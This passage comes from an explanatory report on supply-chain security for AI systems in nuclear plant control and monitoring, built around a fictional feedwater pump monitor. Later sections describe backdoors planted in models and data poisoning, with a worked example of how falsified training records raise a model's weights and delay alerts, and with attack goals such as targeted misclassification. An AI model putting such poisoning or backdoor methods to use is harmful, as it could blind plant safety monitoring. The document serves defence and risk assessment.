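# Supply-chain security of AI systems in nuclear plant control and monitoring

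## AI systems in nuclear plants and the suppliers behind them

Supply-chain security means making sure that nobody has tampered with a product, part, service or update before it reaches the people who rely on it. Nuclear plants have long checked valves and cables for this, and more recently computers. An AI system is an application that uses one or more trained models to predict, recommend or act. Besides its software and hardware, plants have to check the data behind it, which somebody else collected, and the model itself, which no engineer can read line by line as they would a program.

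The systems covered here are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, rather than the office IT used for email and payroll. Much of the OT in a nuclear plant is instrumentation and control, which consists of the sensors, controllers and displays that staff use to monitor and operate the plant.

A hypothetical plant wants early warning of trouble in its cooling-water pumps, so it buys an AI system that estimates how hot each pump's bearings should be and alerts maintenance staff when a bearing runs hotter than that. The system is advisory because it cannot start, stop or slow a pump. The vendor adapted another company's model, trained it partly on records from other plants' pumps, runs it on a server with chips bought from other suppliers, and sends an update twice a year. The plant therefore depends on half a dozen suppliers,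 though it signed a contract with only one.

### From sensors to office networks

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process, with sensors and motors at the bottom and business computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance published on 3 December 2025, uses this model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

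The agencies set out four principles for owners of critical infrastructure. Owners should understand AI and its particular risks, consider whether a given use in OT makes sense, establish governance and testing, and build oversight and failsafe practices (also called "safety and security practices" in the guidance) into any system they install. The table below shows the AI uses that the agencies list at each level alongside the parts of the fictional pump system.

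| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance | The fictional pump system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Temperature and load sensors on each pump |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for example to detect anomalies or hold a known safe state | The motor controller, which contains no AI |
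| 2: local supervision | Operator displays and supervisory control for one process | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | The pump display in the control room |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | The AI system, which reads from the historian |
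| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for paperwork; analysis of exported OT data | The work orders that staff write after an alert |

The agencies say that predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) to levels 4 and 5. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their table covers dams and waterworks as well as reactors, so its entry about controllers that contain models is a reason to ask whether nuclear plants have them, but not evidence that any do. CISA and its partners warn that OT vendors now sell some devices with AI built in, and that some of these may need an internet connection to work. A plant could therefore acquire an AI system without having decided to buy one.

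A device's level shows where it sits, but not how much harm it could do. A nuclear plant's safety systems shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling when readings cross fixed limits. They use sensors and controllers at the same low levels as ordinary equipment, but designers keep them largely separate from everything else. Other control systems regulate feedwater, turbines and pumps in normal running. Monitoring systems interpret readings and leave people or other equipment to act on them. Document assistants search and summarise text. Vendors and journalists use "AI in nuclear operations" for nearly all of these, so the phrase is nearly useless unless they say which kind of system they mean.

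### What plants use now

Much of the AI that US plants have publicly adopted searches documents. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced in late 2024 that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* reports that PG&E brought in eight high-end NVIDIA processors to run the tool on site, without cloud access, so that internal documents would not leave the plant. Workers began by searching public records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in the third quarter of 2025. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, estimated that its staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases and records. She called the tool a copilot and said it was not a decision-maker.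 Axios's *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reported that the work at Diablo Canyon was still going on in August 2026.

That month Atomic Canyon also launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the whole US fleet. One of its assistants uses regulatory and industry documents to answer plain-language questions. Another finds earlier events at other plants that resemble a current problem. According to Austin's (2026) slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors the project, the Electric Power Research Institute manages it and Atomic Canyon develops it, with technical help from the Nuclear Energy Institute and the utility Constellation.

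Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI in 2026 and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Slashdot quoted in *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article describes AI as being integrated into the fleet's "operations", but also explains that NIVA and competing products from a firm called Nuclearn report to humans and are not involved in power plant operations. The first use of the word covers running a plant as a business, including the enormous amount of paperwork these assistants handle, while the second refers to running the plant itself.

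A document assistant does not control the plant. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that if Neutron stopped working, staff would go back to the old databases and paper files. A wrong answer is more serious than no answer. A faulty summary doesn't change the underlying procedure, but a hurried worker might act on the summary and carry the error to the equipment. NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant would move somewhat closer to the equipment by helping staff draw up plans for degraded components. Austin's March 2026 schedule put that module in the second quarter of the year, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot due later in the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

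Even a search tool has a long supply chain. Atomic Canyon trained its FERMI models, which do the retrieval for NIVA, on more than 53 million pages of NRC material. It worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer, and published the models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. NVIDIA made the processors used at Diablo Canyon and has since invested in Atomic Canyon. NIVA adds proprietary records from the industry bodies. Some utilities instead build their own tools using other companies' products. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes how Southern Nuclear developed its AI agents in-house with Microsoft's Copilot.

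Monitoring tools use readings from the plant. Blue Wave AI Labs developed ThermalLimits.ai with Constellation and Southern Nuclear to forecast thermal limits in boiling water reactors, meaning how close the fuel will come to the most heat it may safely produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave the three companies an innovation award for the tool, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. Argonne National Laboratory has developed PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool that combines automated reasoning with a language model that explains to staff what seems to be wrong, according to Human Progress' *Nuclear Power Is Back and Now AI Can Help Manage the Reactors*. PRO-AID does not fit neatly into the agencies' table, which groups language models with office computers, because its language model interprets live plant conditions, though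 only to inform people.

Researchers have let a learned model adjust a research reactor. *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, July 2026) describes an experiment on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho with a conventional digital control loop. They then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and reward. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system sent instructions for moving an auxiliary control rod, and nobody on site moved the rods by hand. PUR-1's own safety systems could override its instructions throughout.

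This experiment used a small university reactor, so it is poor evidence of what commercial plants do or will soon do. But the demonstration included a commercial cloud service from the start, linking computers in Idaho and the reactor in Indiana with a Microsoft cloud environment in Virginia. That is important for anyone who vets suppliers.

The US Department of Energy's Prometheus project aims to halve the time needed to deploy reactors and the cost of running them. Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* calls it a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. Idaho National Laboratory's own project page, *Prometheus*, uses "autonomous operations" in a milder sense, meaning that AI monitors the plant, detects anomalies and recommends actions while humans keep oversight. (The page calls AI "super intelligence", as US federal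 agencies have done since an executive order of 29 September 2026.) The laboratory aims to first deploy the platform by March 2027. Besides the national laboratories and universities, it lists 25 commercial partners, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Westinghouse and Atomic Canyon.

China has announced a more ambitious plan. At a Shanghai technology conference in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes it as a five-layer AI system meant to control reactors from design to decommissioning. However, a conference announcement is weak evidence of what will be built.

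### Training and weights

What these systems share, from the search tool to the control experiment, is a trained model. Suppose that a pump's bearing temperature depends on how hard the motor works and how warm the incoming water is. The simplest useful model would be

T = b + w₁L + w₂C

where T is the estimated bearing temperature in degrees Celsius, L is the motor load in per cent and C is the water temperature. The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the model's weights. Nobody types them in. An algorithm finds them from training data, here a file of past readings from healthy pumps.

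It begins with arbitrary values, say b = 0, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The first record in the file has a load of 80 per cent, water at 20 degrees and a measured bearing temperature of 62 degrees. The model's estimate is 60, which is 2 degrees too low. The algorithm then moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the squared error E:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. With a suitable η, w₁ becomes 0.52 and w₂ becomes 1.005, and the estimate for that record rises to about 61.7. The algorithm goes through thousands of records this way, many times, until the average error stops falling. The vendor then freezes the weights and ships them. At the plant, the system puts live readings into the formula and raises an alert when the measured temperature exceeds the estimate by some margin, perhaps 8 degrees.

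Whoever controls the training data can therefore influence the weights. If the data includes overheating bearings recorded as healthy, the weights come out too high and the alert comes late or never. The algorithm cannot distinguish deliberate mislabeling from careless mistakes.

An engineer can still interpret this model. A w₁ of 0.52 means that each extra per cent of load adds about half a degree, and someone who knows pumps can judge whether that is plausible. Modern neural networks have anywhere from thousands to many billions of weights, which combine through many layers of calculation, and hardly any single weight corresponds to something an engineer would recognise. People call such a model a black box because, although anyone with the file can print out every number in it, they can't tell from reading those numbers how the model will respond to a new input.

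### How much of this is new

In January 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation, held a two-day workshop, funded by the Canadian government, for 23 specialists in AI, supply chains, cyber security and nuclear operations. In the resulting report, published in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Lackner and Zarka (2025) argue that AI systems may bring new supply-chain vulnerabilities into nuclear facilities because they depend heavily on their training data and their calculations are inscrutable.

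Lackner and Zarka describe the challenges as unique or "scaled up" compared with those of other digital systems, so some may be larger versions of existing problems rather than new ones.

The unreadable calculations of AI systems are better described as a scaled-up version of a problem plants already have with conventional digital controllers. An engineer could in theory trace every step a conventional controller takes, but according to the report, this is complicated in practice, and the buyer often lacks the information to try. Plants therefore test the device thoroughly from the outside, though not exhaustively. A plant that has bought closed digital equipment for years is already used to relying on devices it cannot inspect internally.

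If a conventional controller misbehaves, its maker can, as a last resort, search the source code for the faulty or malicious line. A large neural network has no such line, so security depends more on testing. Testing can cover only a small fraction of the situations a model might encounter, so it can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input.

The case for novelty is stronger with training data. For a conventional alarm, an engineer chose the threshold, recorded the reason and can defend it to an inspector. Calibration records are perhaps the closest equivalent to training data in older equipment, but a technician can repeat a calibration in an afternoon, while plant staff cannot re-collect ten years of readings from other operators' pumps. Lackner and Zarka point out that the buyer may know only part of the training data, or none of it. An attacker could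 alter that data years before the sale without access to the product, the vendor's software or the delivery.

Much of the rest of the supply chain is familiar, because AI systems need chips, servers and sometimes cloud services, as does much other equipment. Building the system in-house helps less than a plant might hope, because its own developers would probably depend on the same few makers of models and hardware, and no buyer can trace such a chain to its end.

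The nuclear industry went through a comparable change when it moved from analogue to digital equipment. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025) compares the obstacles to that move with today's, such as limited data and doubts about trustworthiness. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 received the first fully digital instrumentation and control system in 1996. Lackner and Zarka report that about 40 per cent of operating reactors have digital systems, but their figure comes from a 2013 magazine article and the share may well be different today.

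This history is somewhat reassuring because regulators and operators did learn to accept software that nobody could test completely, partly because they could ask how people had designed and written it. Much less of that information is available for a model that a vendor adapted from another developer's model and that was trained on data from a third source.

A reviewer learns more about these problems from the size of the model and the origin of its data than from the label "AI". If the fictional vendor had used the three-weight formula and trained it on the plant's own readings, the system would raise hardly any of the new problems. CISA and its partners make a similar distinction. They note that engineers have used statistical modelling in critical infrastructure for many years, but they focus their guidance on machine learning and language models because these raise more complex questions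 of safety and security.

### What has already come in through suppliers

Counterfeit parts are the most ordinary example. The IAEA has found suspect, counterfeit and fraudulent items among fasteners, piping, and mechanical and electrical components. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office reported that more than 60 per cent of operating US nuclear plants had, or suspected they had, counterfeit or non-conforming parts (cited in Lackner and Zarka). The figure is old and combines forgeries with parts that merely failed to meet a specification, but it does show that unsuitable parts got past the purchasing checks of an industry that prides itself on those checks. Most counterfeiters are presumably trying to make money rather than cause an accident.

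Deliberate sabotage before delivery is rarer but can be far worse. Lackner and Zarka cite an example from outside the nuclear industry, the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 and killed more than 30 people. Israeli agents had reportedly hidden explosives in the devices, which reached Hezbollah under a legitimate company's logo.

In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program then moving rapidly across the internet, infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Nobody had aimed it at the plant, but it got in through a contractor's poorly guarded network connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor was already shut down, and analogue backups kept working.

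Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, was built specifically to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Researchers traced early infections to Iranian industrial companies, some of them suppliers of control equipment, and it probably reached the plant from there on removable drives. There, it altered the instructions that controllers sent to the centrifuges while showing operators recorded readings from normal operation.

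These cases are good evidence that suppliers and contractors can harm a nuclear site, through malice or neglect. None of them involved a trained model, so they can't be used to estimate how often anyone tampers with AI.

### Tampering, false readings and honest error

If a bearing in one of the fictional pumps overheated and the AI system raised no alert, someone might have tampered with the supply chain by poisoning the training data, altering the weights before delivery or hiding a change in last month's update. Investigators would look for evidence in the vendor's records and the delivered files, and would have to warn every other plant that bought the same product.

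The model may be exactly what the vendor meant to deliver and still receive false data. If somebody has tampered with the temperature sensor or the network that carries its readings, the system works correctly on false numbers. Lackner and Zarka list tampered input data separately from tampered training data for this reason. Checks at the vendor's end would not reveal this tampering, but a technician with a hand-held thermometer might detect it in a minute.

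A model can also become inaccurate without anyone having done anything wrong. For example, the plant may have refurbished a pump while the model still produces estimates for the old one. CISA and its partners call this drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, and they list changes to the production process among its causes. Looking for saboteurs would waste time in this case, because the remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data.

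The silence looks the same from the control room whatever its cause, and the causes can combine. Stuxnet probably entered through suppliers, and it then showed operators false readings. An operator who had checked those readings against an independent instrument might have noticed they were false, however the code had entered the plant.

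## Ranking the system by consequence and listing its parts

*A novel approach for analyzing the nuclear supply chain cyber-attack surface* (Eggers, 2020) reports that the average US nuclear plant has about 2,000 critical digital assets, the US regulatory term for digital devices whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness functions. The number has probably risen as plants have replaced analogue equipment. No plant has the staff to trace the origins of every device, so anyone vetting an AI system has to decide how much checking it needs before asking where its parts came from.

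### A monitor for feedwater pumps

The bearing alarm described earlier was simple enough to write out as a formula. The fictional plant now wants a bigger product from the same vendor. It watches the feedwater pumps, which push water into the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils it. It warns staff when a pump is wearing out and when a sensor's readings are creeping away from the true value, a fault that engineers call sensor drift. (This is separate from the model drift described earlier.)

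The system takes one reading a minute from each of 200 sensor channels, which carry temperatures, vibration, flows and motor currents. The plant's historian holds five years of these readings:

5 × 365 × 24 × 60 = 2,628,000 time steps

Across 200 channels that comes to about 526 million individual readings, far more than anyone could look through by eye.

The vendor started with a model that another company had pretrained on sensor readings from many industries. It then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on narrower data), first on pump records from other plants and then on this plant's own five years of history. The finished system runs on a server at the plant. Like the bearing alarm, it is advisory, and the vendor updates it twice a year.

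### Wrong on purpose

Reliability engineers usually treat failures as accidents. Suppose the monitor misses one worn bearing in a hundred, and the plant has three feedwater pumps. If all three had worn bearings and the errors were independent, the chance that the monitor would miss all three would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

But the same model watches all three pumps. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in it could make it overlook all three at once, and could choose the week. The one-in-a-million figure would then be worthless. To rank a system for security, the plant has to assume that an intelligent attacker has chosen the system's errors, and work out the worst that could follow.

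The system's rank depends partly on what it reads, which determines what equipment it can be wrong about and what an intruder could learn from it. It depends much more on what the system can change. If it can change nothing directly, the plant has to consider who acts on its output, how quickly, and whether they would check it first. The plant should also ask what protection would remain if the system caused as much harm as it could. That protection has to be independent of the system, because a backup alarm that takes its readings from the same server, or runs software from the same vendor, might fail along with it.

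This list leaves out likelihood because nobody has good data on how often people tamper with AI systems bound for nuclear plants. If a plant multiplied the harm by a guessed probability, its ranking would mostly reflect the guesses.

### The graded approach

Nuclear engineers already match the strictness of their checks to the harm that a failure could cause, and they call this a graded approach. The IAEA's *Computer Security Approaches to Reduce Cyber Risks in the Nuclear Supply Chain*, published in December 2022, applies it to purchasing, with separate security requirements for items whose compromise would have moderate, high or severe impacts. Experts from eight countries contributed to it. The agency issued it outside its official guidance series, so it is a collection of good practice that binds no one.

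According to the publication, a plant that negotiates a contract can write security requirements into it, but one that orders a standard item from a catalogue can't, and has to add its own protections or accept the risk. An AI system can involve both kinds of purchase. The fictional plant negotiates with its vendor, but the vendor may have downloaded the pretrained model under a standard licence. In that case, the plant can negotiate requirements with the vendor but not with the model's developer.

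The IAEA publication lists four ways a buyer can treat a risk: reduce it, accept it, avoid it or share it. The plant could reduce the risk from its pump monitor by keeping an independent alarm, or avoid a larger risk by not connecting the monitor to the pump controls. Sharing means passing some of the risk to whoever can manage it best, perhaps the vendor, who deals directly with the model's developer. The plant can also share risk through insurance, which covers the cost of a broken pump but doesn't help keep the pump running.

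British operators are trying out a scheme of this kind. *Enhancing Supply Chain Cyber Assurance in the Nuclear Sector* (Melekwe, Smith and Rouncefield) describes workshops at which the UK civil nuclear industry adapted a Ministry of Defence model. The buyer answers a short questionnaire about a contract, and the answers place the contract at one of five cyber risk levels. The level determines which controls the supplier must have. The ministry had put more than 57,300 contracts through its version in five years, so the method evidently works at scale.

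The questionnaire has no question about what a product could do to equipment, which is a weakness for AI in OT. Its six original questions cover what information the supplier will hold, how sensitive it is and whether the supplier can connect to the buyer's network. The nuclear industry added a seventh about sensitive nuclear information. A pump monitor and a pump controller that handled the same data would therefore be assigned the same level. A plant that used the scheme for an AI system would need to add a question about physical consequences.

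### Ranking the pump monitor

The fictional plant uses the three impact labels from the IAEA publication with its own definitions. A moderate impact causes a loss of money or electricity output while every protection still works. A high impact disturbs the plant enough that the reactor's safety systems have to act. A severe impact stops a safety system from acting. The table ranks the monitor as the vendor sells it, then a version that could adjust pump speed by itself.

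| | Monitor that only warns staff | Version that adjusts pump speed |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | 200 channels, through the historian | The same channels, but without delay |
| What it can change | Nothing directly | The flow of feedwater, within the limits that the pump controller enforces |
| Who acts on its output | Maintenance staff, over hours or days | The pump controller, within seconds |
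| Independent protection | Conventional pump alarms and automatic cut-outs, inspection rounds, reactor safety systems | Limits in the pump controller, operators who notice in time, reactor safety systems |
| Worst plausible result | A damaged pump, lost output or needless repairs | Loss of steady feedwater, forcing the reactor to shut down |
| Impact | Moderate | High |

The advisory version could do harm by raising false alarms as well as by staying silent. In their guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators into further mistakes, and that staff who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-related information when the AI misses it. If so, the independent protection in the table could weaken over the years without anyone deciding to remove it, because inspection rounds protect the pump only if technicians still look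 properly.

The sensor-drift warnings deserve more suspicion than the pump warnings because a false one could lead a technician to recalibrate an accurate sensor. If a control or safety system also relied on that sensor, the advisory system would affect it through the recalibration, and a moderate ranking would be too low. The plant therefore checks which of the 200 channels share sensors with other systems. It also requires technicians to compare a sensor against a reference instrument before recalibrating it in response to a warning, and the "moderate" ranking depends on that rule.

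In an intermediate design, the screen recommends a pump speed and an operator presses a button to accept it. The system is still formally advisory, but operators who have accepted 500 recommendations in a row may well accept the next one without thinking. The plant would therefore be wise to rank the system as though it controlled the pump.

### Where parts change hands

Once the plant has ranked the system, it can trace the system's parts. A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could try to enter it, affect it or take data from it. Eggers extends the idea to include everything that happened to a device before it arrived at the plant.

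The resulting map follows a digital control system from design to decommissioning. Hardware, software and firmware (the built-in code that starts and runs a device) follow separate paths until an integrator puts them together. System information, such as design documents and passwords, is vulnerable at every stage. For each stage, the map shows who is responsible and where tampering could occur. These places, which Eggers calls touchpoints, include factories, offices, warehouses, online code stores and the journeys between them. The map also shows six types of attack: stealing designs or data, substituting a counterfeit, altering the specification, altering the development tools, inserting something malicious, and tampering with settings.

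Eggers's running example is a smart transmitter, a fairly simple device that converts a sensor's signal into a digital reading and back into a current. More than a dozen organisations around the world may have a hand in making one. Each new stage, organisation and touchpoint adds to the chance of an attack, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each of n handovers had the same independent probability p of compromise, the probability of at least one compromise would be

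P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the formula gives about 11 per cent for a dozen handovers and about 26 per cent for thirty. Nobody knows the true value of p, and it surely differs between handovers, so the formula is no use for prediction, but it does explain Eggers's advice to simplify designs and shorten the list of parts.

Each update is also a handover, and updates continue for as long as the plant uses the product. In 2014 an employee at Japan's Monju fast breeder reactor downloaded a software update on a control-room computer connected to the business network. The update contained a hidden remote-access program, which sent company data to outsiders.

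The map is a conceptual framework and includes no data on how often each kind of attack occurs. The IAEA publication includes an adapted version, but Eggers was one of that publication's main contributors, so its inclusion there isn't independent support. The publication adds that some organisations outside the supply chain belong in the analysis. An intruder who broke into the files of a regulator or an independent assessor, for example, could learn a good deal about the plant.

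### What AI adds to the map

Eggers designed the map for conventional digital equipment, and it has no separate path for training data or model weights, but the six types of attack still apply. An attacker could substitute a model file much as they could a chip, and tamper with training data much as they could with settings.

The data path begins years before the sale, however, with technicians at other plants recording pump readings they had no reason to guard as part of a future product. The fictional plant also becomes one of the vendor's suppliers, because it has to send the vendor five years of readings to get a model tuned to its own pumps. CISA and its partners point out that a central store of operational data would help an attacker plan a more precisely targeted attack.

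Eggers and Sample (2020), in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, distinguish the data used to train a model, the validation data developers use to check it, and the live readings it processes afterwards. An entry in the parts list that just says "data" would hide these differences. For instance, someone could make a poor model pass its checks by altering only the validation data.

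Training also mixes the influence of all the data into the model's weights, so a vendor can't remove bad data from a finished model the way a technician can replace a suspect circuit board or a programmer can replace a suspect library (a package of ready-made code). If the vendor discovers that one plant's pump records were false, it will usually have to train the model again without them. It needs to know which data went into each version to identify the ones to retrain.

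Eggers argues that attacks aimed at a particular installation are more likely late in the supply chain, because early suppliers seldom know where their product will end up. By that reasoning, fine-tuning deserves closer attention than the original training. The pretrained model's developers probably never heard of the fictional plant, while those who fine-tuned it used the plant's own readings. A flaw in the pretrained model could still reach the plant by accident, along with every other customer.

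### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, a plant with such a list can search it quickly to see whether it is affected. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with partner agencies in several countries, calls for 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and dependencies.

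One of the eight is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, so a buyer can use it to confirm that they received the file on the list. If the author of the list leaves a field empty, they should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it. The buyer then knows whether to press the vendor for the answer or look elsewhere.

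The ordinary parts list is a poor fit for AI because its authors may leave out files that aren't code, such as a model's weights and training data. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may have components that the 17 fields do not capture, and refer readers to the G7 countries' work on the subject.

The G7's cyber security agencies first outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Germany's federal cyber security office (BSI). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May 2026 with a detailed set of 50 fields in seven groups, meant to supplement the ordinary software bill of materials. Ten fields describe the list itself, nine the system as a whole, thirteen each model and ten each dataset. The remaining eight cover infrastructure, security measures and performance.

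For the pump monitor, the most useful fields are probably those that record where the model and its data came from. The model's description should name the base model, and its training properties should explain how the vendor fine-tuned it. Each dataset's provenance entry should give its sources and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. Hashes for the model and the datasets would let an investigator confirm later which versions the vendor used. The infrastructure group can link to a separate list of hardware.

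All of this is voluntary, and ways to produce such lists are still developing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) mentions that groups within OWASP, a software-security community, are exploring open-source tools to produce them.

Even a complete list would leave the plant with much to find out. A matching hash shows that a file is the one on the list, but not whether somebody poisoned the file before the list's author calculated the hash. A digital signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but a vendor can sign an incomplete list. The plant also cannot normally confirm from a set of weights that the vendor trained them on the datasets it named. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that a list is not enough unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as scanners for known vulnerabilities.

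The working group also considered a field for how much a system can decide or do by itself, which would have helped buyers judge the harm from a compromise. It left the field out, partly because countries may cover this in their safety rules. The two versions of the pump monitor could therefore have almost identical lists, with the same model, hash and libraries. The new connection to the pump controller might appear only in the description of how data flows through the system. A plant therefore can't rank the system from the list alone.

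### The pump monitor's parts

Staff at the fictional plant ask the vendor for a list with both the ordinary and the AI fields, then add the handovers from Eggers's map. The last column shows what information is still missing.

| Part | Source | Where it changes hands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant history: 2,628,000 time steps, 200 channels | The plant's historian | Plant to vendor, as an exported file | Which past readings came from faulty sensors |
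| Other plants' pump records | Several operators | Operators to vendor | Operators' names, which the vendor withholds |
| Pretrained model | Another AI company | Public download site to vendor | Its training data, unknown to the vendor |
| Fine-tuning code, settings and validation data | The vendor | Vendor's office to rented cloud computers | Settings, which the vendor withholds |
| Software libraries | Mostly open-source projects | Public code stores to vendor | Who maintains some of the smaller ones |
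| Finished model file | The vendor | Vendor to integrator to plant | None about the file; much about how it behaves |
| Server, chips and firmware | A server maker and its suppliers | Factories to distributor to integrator | Most suppliers below the server maker |
| Cloud service used for fine-tuning | A large cloud company | Plant data goes in, weights come out | Who else had access |
| Installation and connection to the historian | The integrator | Integrator's laptop to plant server | What else the laptop has connected to |
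| Live readings | The plant's sensors | Sensors to historian to monitor | Little, if the plant maintains its sensors |
| Updates, twice a year | The vendor | Vendor's website to plant, on a portable drive | What the next one will contain |

The plant chose to host the system on site, but its five years of readings and the model's weights both passed through a cloud company's rented computers before delivery. Someone reading only the contract might miss this. The plant should expect a revised parts list with each update, since CISA and its partners recommend a new one for every version. The plant restricts who can see the finished list because an attacker could use it as a guide to the system.

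### Where the map runs out

Every gap in the last column could in principle be filled, but the plant will never fill them all. The IAEA publication acknowledges that identifying every supplier in a chain is difficult. Eggers found that buyers often concentrate on their first-tier suppliers, the companies they deal with directly, while attackers are more likely to target a smaller firm further down the chain with weaker defences. A plant therefore tends to know least about the suppliers most likely to be attacked. Software alone can have too many components for even a patient investigator to trace. Eggers cites a 2019 analysis of 500 applications, which contained more than 450 component releases each on average, 85 per cent of them open source.

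A developer may also withhold details of its training data as a trade secret, or may have gathered so much data from so many places that it no longer has a full record. Even an "open" model may come without this information. Lackner and Zarka distinguish open-source models, whose components anyone can study and change, from open-weight models, whose developers release the weights and little else. The fictional vendor could fine-tune an open-weight model without learning what data it was originally trained on.

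Some suppliers are well known but hard to replace. According to Eggers, only one of the ten largest chip foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, had its headquarters in the United States in 2019, and the government of Abu Dhabi indirectly owned it. The ranking is old, but foundries are expensive to build, and a nuclear plant can't simply order its processors from a supplier it prefers. Most vendors also can't afford to train a large base model. Building the monitor in-house would remove some handovers, but the plant would still depend on a few makers of chips and models. Eggers notes that plants' in-house designs often contain ordinary commercial components.

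Eggers recommends exclusivity, meaning that as few organisations as possible should handle a product, because each one gives attackers a possible way in. But if the whole industry relies on the same few trusted suppliers, one compromise could affect many plants at once. A plant might also buy a second monitor from a competing vendor as a cross-check and find that both vendors had started from the same pretrained model. Detecting this overlap is one of the better uses of an AI bill of materials, since comparing the two lists would reveal it if both vendors had recorded their models' ancestry.

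The graded approach also determines how far to trace each part. For the advisory monitor, the fictional plant accepts "unknown" for the pretrained model's training data because the plant's conventional pump alarms don't depend on the model. But it insists on learning which operators supplied the pump records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, so that it can ask them how they collected the data. If the vendor proposed to let the same model adjust pump speed, the plant would re-examine every gap in the table, and might well refuse the connection if the vendor still couldn't account for the model's origins.

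## Checking the training data

The parts list names most of the data used to train the fictional plant's pump monitor, but that data can still be false. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the resulting model behaves incorrectly.

### How false records change a model

Training for the simple bearing formula began with a record of 80 per cent load, water at 20 degrees and a bearing at 62 degrees. The model estimated 60 degrees for the bearing, so the algorithm raised its weights slightly. If someone had changed the recorded 62 to 72, the estimate would have looked 12 degrees too low instead of 2, and the algorithm would have taken a step six times as large. The load weight would have risen from 0.5 to 0.62 and the water weight from 1 to 1.03, which would have raised the estimate for a healthy bearing under those conditions to about 70 degrees. Because the system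 raises an alert at 8 degrees above its estimate, the bearing could have reached about 78 degrees before triggering one.

The accurate records that followed would have brought the weights back down. If one record in a hundred overstated the temperature by 10 degrees, and these records covered all loads and water temperatures evenly, the finished estimates would be about 0.1 degrees too high, which is too small to matter. With only three weights, the model cannot learn a rare exception without changing its other estimates.

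A neural network with millions of weights has enough capacity to fit the genuine records closely and still learn a false answer for a narrow set of conditions, since few genuine records cover those conditions. An attacker can therefore poison a large model with a small number of false records.

### Three aims

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. The crudest goal is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. An attacker could do this to the pump monitor by swapping the labels "healthy" and "worn", but would need to swap them on a large share of the records. The plant would probably notice during acceptance tests because the monitor would be wrong so often. Careless labelling has the same effect and is presumably far more common.

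An attacker may instead want the model to be wrong about a single case chosen in advance, such as one pump with one pattern of wear, and accurate otherwise. The attacker has to predict what that case will look like in the readings, which is hard with real machinery, but doesn't have to interfere again after training.

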